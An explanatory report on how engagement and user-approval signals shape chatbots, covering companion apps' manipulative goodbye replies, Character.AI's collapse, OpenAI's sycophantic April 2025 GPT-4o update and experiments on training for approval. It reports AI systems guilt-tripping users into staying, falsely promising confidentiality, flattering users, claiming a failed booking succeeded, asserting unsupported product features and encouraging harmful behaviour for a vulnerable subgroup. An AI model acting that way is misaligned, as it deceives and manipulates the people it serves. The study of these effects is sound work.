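
### What happens when people say goodbye

Under Chai's first kind of label, a reply that lets Ben go to bed always counts as a failure, and one that gets two more messages out of him counts as a success. Meta's model trained on heart reactions had the opposite problem and said goodbye too early. Whether a model learns to prolong conversations or end them depends on which reaction the company records.

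De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies by hand. Manipulative replies included guilt trips, hints about what the user would miss, and role-played attempts to stop the user from leaving.

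| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, did not behave this way, so companions don't have to. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five, even though its published method should reward clinging to users. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behavior comes from training, developers' instructions or something else, so the audit is weak evidence about the effects of engagement training.

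To measure how a companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye affects people, researchers had 1,161 adults chat with one for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or carry on. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
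|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

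The hint got the most extra messages and didn't make people more likely to say they would quit, so a company that watched both engagement and cancellations would see no reason to remove it. A general assistant could use the same trick by holding back part of an answer and offering to give the rest in the next message, though an offer of further help is often just useful.

The experiment used paid participants and a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether people would tire of these replies after a month. It also didn't test whether anything the chatbot said was correct.

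### Popular companions that didn't pay

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created. Its investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its two founders. *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026) reports that the company then shifted from building its own leading models toward entertainment. Its next chief executive said it had over 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, and annualized revenue of just over $30 million.

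That works out at about $1.50 per monthly user per year.

Advertising brought in more money but did not make Character.ai profitable. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that monthly ad sales grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, while the company was losing $8 million a month and computing made up 45% of its costs. Families had also sued, blaming the app for teenagers' suicides and self-harm. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025. It settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026.

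Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to the company's court filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. Koebler adds that the company had made its product worse to save money, which would be cost-cutting rather than engagement-seeking use crowding out truth-seeking use.

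In December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a license to some of the technology for $20 million. A court hearing was still to come, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

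The sale also covers user accounts, and 42 attorneys general had objected to the company auctioning people's chats, including those from 2.1 million minors' accounts, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that consumer groups testing the app earlier had met a character posing as a therapist, which promised them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me." This reassuring answer was false, and someone who asks a therapist about privacy wants a true answer, even in an app made for role-play.

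Replika, launched in 2017 and still running, offers each user a single AI friend. *Replika AI Companion* lists a free plan of around 100 messages and a paid plan with unlimited chat for $79.99 a year. Like other subscriptions, the paid plan rewards the company for renewals more than for long conversations. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has since launched an assistant that helps groups plan trips and share calendars, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*.

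This evidence weakens links 1 and 2 of the chain, which require engagement-seeking use to grow faster or earn more, and the firm to follow it. Character.AI had enormous engagement but couldn't turn it into a profit. A larger company might succeed, since it could spread the cost of its models over other products and sell ads more effectively. But a firm choosing where to grow in late 2026 would not conclude from Character.AI that companionship is lucrative.

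Link 4 barely applies to these apps because they had little truth-seeking use to crowd out. Few people relied on Character.AI for facts, and the company called itself an "entertainment platform" in its bankruptcy filings, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

### Does companionship reach general assistants?

OpenAI faced this question before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika was one of the outside developers using OpenAI's language model, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Many users fell in love with their Replikas. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts.

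Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought that letting Replika use the model was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. (It later planned to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT itself, then abandoned the idea.)

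The dispute was about dependence and safety, and hardly addressed the accuracy of answers to everyone else. Replika used OpenAI's model as a customer, so its users' attachment didn't necessarily affect how OpenAI trained that model. The risk is greater when one company runs both the companion and the assistant, as xAI and Meta do.

xAI added companions to its Grok app in July 2025, beginning with an anime character called Ani. A month later, 404 Media reported that Grok's website had exposed the instructions behind several characters, including Ani and a "crazy conspiracist." They were ordinary written instructions, which suggests that the companions are personas on a general Grok model, although xAI may have given them extra training as well. Instructions like these affect only the conversations that use them. If Ana asks the standard Grok about her café, Ani's instructions play no part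 in the answer.

Since 2024, Meta has let people create AI characters built on Llama, the family of models that also ran its general assistant at the time. In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta rule book that covered both the characters and the assistant. It would have allowed a chatbot to say that doctors treat late-stage colon cancer with quartz crystals, because no policy required information to be accurate. That is a low standard for an assistant, but nothing in the Reuters report suggests that Meta set it to suit the characters.

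The companions at both companies seem to share a model with the assistant, but this would change the assistant's answers only if the company also trained that model on companion users' reactions or chose between versions of it by how much those users like them. A company can avoid doing either by using Chai's method, best-of-N selection, which works outside the chatbot and could be switched on for companions alone.

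I know of no public evidence that Ani or Meta's characters made either company's general assistant less accurate. The closest evidence is the drop in helpfulness in Meta's experiment with hearts, which involved ordinary Meta AI users. People can also use an assistant as a companion when it isn't sold as one, as many did with GPT-4o, and their reactions are then mixed with everyone else's.

### What the law covers

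Lawmakers have focused on children, self-harm and people who mistake a chatbot for a person. New York's companion chatbot law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a human.

California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It also requires a suicide-prevention procedure and adds protections for minors, including regular suggestions to take a break. Its definition of a companion chatbot depends partly on whether the chatbot can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship, so the law may well cover some general assistants. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted features that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that restriction.

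In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders didn't impose any new rules on chatbots.

China's draft rules on human-like chatbots, published in December 2025, were the strictest on engagement. They would have barred companies from making addiction a design goal and from obstructing users who want to leave, which would cover most of the tactics in the goodbye study. They would also have prohibited misleading people into unreasonable decisions, which is closer to requiring accuracy than anything in the two American laws.

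Apple will require companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interactions to have an 18+ rating by January 12, 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026).

The American laws require users to be told only that the chatbot isn't human, and the chatbot can contradict even that. In November 2026, two Character.AI characters, one playing Oscar Wilde, said they were human when asked, according to Phillips in *The Ticker Tape*. A notice on the screen may satisfy the law while the character says the opposite. Neither state's law requires a general assistant's other answers to be correct, so an assistant could comply with both while praising Ana's plan and leaving out the rent.

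## ChatGPT in 2025: training on what users preferred

Unlike the companion apps, ChatGPT has a great deal of truth-seeking use to lose. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version that flattered its users. It did so partly because people had liked the version in a test, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI has published its own account, and journalists have added details, some of which come only from unnamed employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

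### Counting who comes back

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in 2022 after working on consumer products at Dropbox and Instacart. He says that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial because researchers were used to judging a project by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

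Users' preferences were already influencing which versions OpenAI launched. In August 2024, it released an update to GPT-4o that, according to its release notes, users "tend to prefer." OpenAI couldn't say exactly how the answers had changed because it was still working out how to measure and describe such differences.

### Millions of choices between two answers

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same message so the user can choose the better one. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices. People involved in the training told The Wall Street Journal that staff called this practice *local user preference optimization*, or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day, according to excerpts of the Journal's reporting posted by the blogger ziyunli.

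With that many choices, training can pick up even a slight preference for agreeable answers. Suppose users choose the more agreeable answer 52% of the time. The standard error of a share near 50% is about √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons that is 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish 52% from chance, but with a million it is only 0.05 points, small enough to make the preference clear.

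These choices also come too early to register mistakes like the one about Ana's rent.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that training on user signals significantly raised daily active users on OpenAI's internal dashboards. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. OpenAI hasn't published its size.

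Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. People may still have had good reasons to prefer them, since those tests don't measure whether an explanation is clear or a letter is well written. Even so, usage could rise a lot without much improvement in the kinds of answer that are easiest to check.

The Journal reports that some staff had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular.

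### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had already been training on some user feedback. For the April update, it added another reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its post-mortem, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the new signal and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

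Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.60. The first change adds a thumbs signal that gives them 0.40 and 0.80 but has a weight of only 0.3. The second change, perhaps to memory, adds 0.10 to the flattering answer. The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both.

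| What the developer includes | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal and thumbs | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Main signal and the second change | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The candid answer wins until the developer makes both changes. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it needed to test the combined model for sycophancy. Its pre-launch checks included no such test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

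Engineers made many candidate versions and tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety with some users in an A/B test, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway, citing positive reactions from the users who had tried it.

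OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. In its release notes, it described the new version as more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes." Users immediately complained that the model flattered them. One person mocked the flattery by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." The same model probably wouldn't have given Ana a frank answer about her rent.

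OpenAI's public rules already prohibited its models from flattering people, as Fortune pointed out at the time. Late Sunday, the company changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, a late-March version called GG.

People preferred HH in the test but hated it after launch. One possible explanation is that the test averaged the reactions of many people, while the complaints came from the most vocal ones. Another is that someone can choose the more flattering of two answers and still dislike a chatbot that flatters them all day, which comparing answers one pair at a time would miss.

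### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and The New York Times agree that user feedback contributed to the problem and that OpenAI gave good test results more weight than some testers' doubts. They differ on how much staff knew and on what the rollback restored.

| Question | OpenAI | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff notice sycophancy before launch? | Hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag it, though some said the model "felt" slightly off | Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss it, three employees said |
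| Why did HH look good in the A/B test? | The users who tried it seemed to like it | They also came back to it more often, four employees said |
| What went wrong in training? | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| What did users get back? | A version with "more balanced responses" | A version that was also sycophantic |

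The first disagreement matters because it affects how easily the failure could happen again. A company that missed a problem can add a test for it. But if staff had already identified the problem and managers still went with the usage figures, a new test would help only if managers acted on the results. The two accounts might both be literally true, since OpenAI refers only to its hands-on testing and admits that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But someone who read only the post-mortem would probably think staff were less aware of the problem than they were.

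The newspaper's account of the rollback is more convincing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which includes both GG and HH. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had told users only that they were back on a version with "more balanced behavior," which could be true compared with HH.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further than GG, the March update, because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. So the version that flattered people was also better for some truth-seeking use. It could have helped a programmer while giving a worse answer to someone asking about a quarrel or a business plan.

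OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process and to block a launch over a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help, but only if OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction well, because HH would have passed if the measure were return visits.

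### Is coming back a sign of usefulness?

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement," according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because, it says, coming back shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

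This defense is reasonable up to a point. Counting return visits doesn't reward an assistant for dragging out a conversation, and people who keep getting bad answers may go elsewhere. In Chai's experiments, the model that produced the longest conversations wasn't the best at bringing people back. A company that judges its assistant by return visits should therefore serve its users better than one that judges it by time spent in conversation.

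But if the four employees are right, HH shows that a more sycophantic model can also bring people back more often. Suppose ChatGPT praises Ana's plan and she returns every day for a month to work on the menu. OpenAI would count each visit as a small sign of success, even though the first answer was a costly mistake.

OpenAI could learn more by asking some users a few months later how a decision turned out. That would be slower and more expensive than counting visits, and many people wouldn't answer.

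### GPT-5 and the protests

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the popular GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, GPT-5 also seemed to make up facts less often. The switch counts against the idea that a company will always give in to users' taste for validation.

The launch caused what Platformer called the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the biggest complaint on a ChatGPT forum was the sudden loss of GPT-4o. Some people complained for reasons other than warmth. They had built creative work around the old model, and OpenAI had removed several models at once without giving them time to adapt.

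GPT-5 also had technical problems. Its *router*, which chose whether a fast model or a slower *reasoning model* should handle each message, was unreliable at first. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, which can take minutes but tends to produce better answers to hard questions. In Fortune (2025), the startup founder Anand Chowdhary said the router felt "like magic" when it worked, but ChatGPT felt "broken" when it didn't. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults and raised usage limits.

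Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "screwed some things up in the rollout" and hadn't considered how attached some people were to GPT-4o. Within days, the company brought the model back for paying users. It soon became a standard option in their model menu, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

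This was a fairly good solution to the conflict between different kinds of use, because people who loved GPT-4o could choose it while everyone else kept GPT-5 as the default. But OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the next two models it gave to everyone.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told The New York Times that he said the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

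The account of this goal comes from unnamed employees, but it fits what Turley has said openly about tracking use. The team could reach the target without making answers more flattering, by offering a faster app, better images or more accurate answers. The target still makes a more flattering model tempting if that model brings people back, and the April test suggested that such a model could.

GPT-5.1 followed in November. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe it as smarter and more conversational. OpenAI also gave users more control over its tone. The company attributes the change to feedback, and there is no public evidence that the usage target caused it.

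On December 1, Altman announced a "code red" in another memo, after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI would postpone other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that the postponed work included the Sora video generator, and that Altman wanted staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals."

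The Journal interpreted this as a call to rely more on the kind of data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, and reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects. The Journal's interpretation is plausible, but "better use" could also mean filtering the data, for example by giving less weight to a thumbs-up on an answer that merely praises the user. The memo shows what Altman wanted but not how OpenAI changed its training afterward.

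The evidence from other parts of the memo is mixed. Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalized. But Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* reports that he told staff OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose the better of two answers. Aiming for the top of that ranking gives a company another reason to train for what people like.

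ChatGPT's growth slowed after GPT-5. It reached 910 million weekly users in early 2026, but OpenAI's leaders had hoped for a billion by the end of 2025, according to The Information. The leaders told investors that growth had picked up thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at workplace tasks. Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*.

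Because the models changed in both ways at once, we can't tell from these figures how much of the recovery came from warmth. The slowdown is just as hard to explain, because GPT-5 was colder but also a smaller improvement than many people had expected, and Google's assistant was gaining users.

### Why free users lost automatic reasoning

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI announced in its release notes that ChatGPT would stop automatically switching users on its free plan and cheap Go plan to a reasoning model when a question seemed to need one. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice."

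It is less clear that usage figures drove the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes a Wired report in which one unnamed source said the router had reduced daily active users because people didn't want to wait. OpenAI gave Wired a similar explanation, that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, but it didn't mention daily users.

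Cost is another possible reason. Shortly after GPT-5's launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. Reasoning models cost more to run, and free users don't pay for them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change mainly as a way to save money.

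OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers. This fits the cost explanation well, though subscribers may also be more patient because they ask harder questions. OpenAI later shortened a reasoning model's default thinking time because users preferred faster answers, which makes the speed explanation plausible too. Speed and cost probably both mattered, but the evidence for the link to daily users is one person's account.

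The change probably made ChatGPT worse for some truth-seeking users. A free user who asked a hard question and didn't know about the Thinking option could now get a quick answer where ChatGPT would previously have spent longer on the problem. But this is poor evidence of crowding out. Someone who wants a quick answer may also want a correct one, so a preference for speed isn't the same as engagement-seeking use. And if OpenAI made the change mainly to save money, it wasn't adapting ChatGPT to a different use.

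The router had also sent people who showed signs of acute distress to models that handled such conversations better. OpenAI said its fast models had since become good enough to handle these conversations themselves, and that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

### GPT-4o's retirement and later models

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions. If so, the number would be several times larger.

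Some users protested again, and a few tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's service for developers, where it was still available. Business customers could keep using it in their customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The 0.1% figure is good evidence that few people were determined to keep GPT-4o, but it doesn't measure how many wanted a warm or agreeable assistant. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and many people never change the default. OpenAI had also made its newer models warmer, so GPT-4o's share may be small partly because some of its former fans found the newer models good enough.

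OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. Given this statement and the work on reward models that Christina Kim described in 2025, OpenAI probably still uses user signals in training. The release notes don't give the weight of each signal.

Some changes since then would probably have reduced engagement. Later in March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The companion-app experiment found that hinting at more to come was the most effective way to keep people from leaving, so a company that cared only about messages sent would have kept those phrases. In May, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5.5 Instant, which it described as more factually reliable and less likely to ask unnecessary follow-up questions. These are OpenAI's own descriptions,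 but they don't suggest a steady drift toward engagement.

### The chain in ChatGPT's case

The strongest evidence concerns link 3, where the metric enters training or design. OpenAI itself says that it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal and that users' positive reactions led it to launch the April update, so this part of the case doesn't depend on anonymous staff. There is no evidence that OpenAI used daily active users directly as a training reward. The employees who described the A/B test said that return visits helped determine which finished version won the test.

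Link 2 also looks strong, since OpenAI says it tracks return visits, and employees described a target for daily users. But the daily user count includes both people who want tax advice and people who want a bedtime story, so OpenAI could raise it by serving either kind of use.

Link 1 is weak because nothing in these accounts shows that engagement-seeking use was growing faster than truth-seeking use or bringing in more money. The feedback that made GPT-4o more flattering came from ChatGPT's users in general, most of whom weren't using it for companionship. This case better fits the conflict within a single advice-seeker.

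OpenAI's own account supports link 4. It admits that the answers from HH, the April version, were "overly supportive but disingenuous" and that the model validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, which is a loss of epistemic reliability. HH lasted only a few days, but OpenAI replaced it with GG, which Altman's criticism also covered, and GPT-4o remained the default until August.

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told one of them, a recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. He needed to know whether the formula was any good, so this was a failure of truth-seeking use as well as a danger to his health.

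These cases can't show how common such answers were or how many resulted from user signals. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which is a separate problem. Controlled experiments are needed to separate the effect of training for approval from other causes.

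## Experiments: what training for approval does to truthfulness

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much of ChatGPT's flattery came from users' clicks. Experimenters can isolate the cause by training a copy of a model for approval (link 3) and checking whether its answers are worse than the original's (link 4).

### Customers who rate the assistant too early

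The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech without regard for whether it is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much more of it a shopping assistant produces after being trained for customer satisfaction.

In the test, a customer sees the prices of three products and names one feature the product must have. The assistant also sees each product's specifications, which may list the feature as present, list it as absent, or not mention it. The assistants were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small open models from Meta.

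Much of the same team had already trained these assistants for another paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger model played the customer and chose the more satisfying conversation from each pair. It chose before finding out whether the product was suitable, just as ChatGPT's users choose between two answers before acting on either. The team trained the assistants on 10,000 of these choices.

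*Machine Bullshit* compares the assistants before and after this training, using 3,600 scenarios about the cheapest of the three products. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| What the specifications said | Assistant said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

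Llama-2-7b changed by similar amounts. The association between the specifications and the assistant's claims weakened, with Cramér's V falling from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

The training did much less to the model's internal beliefs. Liang and colleagues estimated these by asking the model about the feature in multiple-choice form and recording the probability it gave each option. They then calculated

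Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 if they are unrelated. (A consistent liar would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.) Training raised the index by 0.285. So the model mostly didn't become confused about the products. It became less likely to report what it knew.

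This conclusion depends on treating multiple-choice answers as beliefs. The team trained the model on conversations, so its multiple-choice answers may have changed less simply because the format was different. Either way, a company that tested only the model's knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

The trained assistant could also mislead without making a plainly false claim. One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the specifications didn't give the screen type for two of the three sets. Before training, the assistant said so. After training, it said those two sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks."

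Four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and unsupported claims, became 27% to 58% more common in the shop. On two sets of questions about other subjects, the increases were only 4% to 10%. These measurements are less reliable than the counts of false claims because human raters often disagreed about which replies belonged in each category.

The main weakness is that the team rewarded only satisfaction, and the simulated customer couldn't look up the specifications. That comes close to inviting the assistant to lie. Ana is in a similar position to the customer when she asks about her café, but a company that trained an assistant on her reaction would normally reward other things too.

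### Votes, sales and likes

On social media, approval comes from an audience as well as from the person being answered. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. They counted a comment as successful if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. The reward model predicted success correctly 71% of the time.

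Scott and Roberts used it to train six models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained one version of each model on ordinary chat conversations and another on Reddit threads, then compared both with the original on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions.

All six models scored lower after training on ordinary chats. After training on Reddit threads, the two Falcon models and Llama 8B scored lower, but all three Pythia models scored higher. Scott and Roberts write that factuality fell in every condition, but their table shows the Pythia increases. Those increases look suspicious because the 70-million and 1-billion-parameter models ended up with almost identical scores, −5.435 and −5.436. Something may have gone wrong in their training.

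Training can also make a model forget things, whatever the reward. To check for this, Scott and Roberts gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores fell by at most one percentage point after training on the ordinary chats and at most three after training on the Reddit threads, so they think forgetting is an unlikely explanation. This is reasonable for Falcon 7B, which began with a score of 65%, but the test provides little evidence about the Pythia models, which began at 20% to 25%, no better than guessing among four options. Training the same models in the same way with a reward unrelated to approval would be a stronger check.

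Sycophancy followed a different pattern from truthfulness. After the ordinary chats, five of the six models became less likely to agree with the user, and only Llama 8B became more likely to. This makes sense if Reddit readers reward a confident or funny reply, even one that contradicts the person it answers. Training for an audience's approval may therefore cause different errors from training for the user's approval.

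El and Zou also rewarded models for pleasing an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. The table covers the version of their method that also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o identified the false claims.

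| Task | Model | Contests won against the original model | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

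False claims rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims.

These rates are much less dramatic than the paper's headline figures. The "188.6% more disinformation" comes from the last row, where the share of false posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is still a serious increase. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" comes from the first row and amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two rounds the rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

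The headline figures for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. The run that raised sales by 6.3 percentage points increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, not 14.0%.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 pairs (56%). This suggests that the simulated shoppers were fairly realistic, but it doesn't show that people chose those descriptions because of false claims. When El and Zou gave the simulated audience demographic profiles instead of life stories, the models still became more persuasive, but election disinformation did not increase on average. Taken together, their evidence that training for approval increases false claims is weaker than the evidence from the shopping experiment alone.

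### Misleading only the users who reward it

A company might hope its assistant will learn to reassure Ben and be frank with Ana. Williams and Carroll showed in 2024 that a small model can learn to treat two kinds of user differently, but the outcome in their experiment was bad.

Researchers had Llama-3-8B talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

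In another setting, users asked for help with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement of the harmful behavior. The model learned to give that encouragement to the second group and sound advice to everyone else, even when the second group made up only 2% of users.

An ordinary safety test could easily miss this. If a tester samples 100 users at random, about two will belong to the vulnerable group, and there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none will. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

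Williams and Carroll tried two remedies, mixing safety examples into the training and having another model remove problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings, but the remaining manipulation was sometimes subtler.

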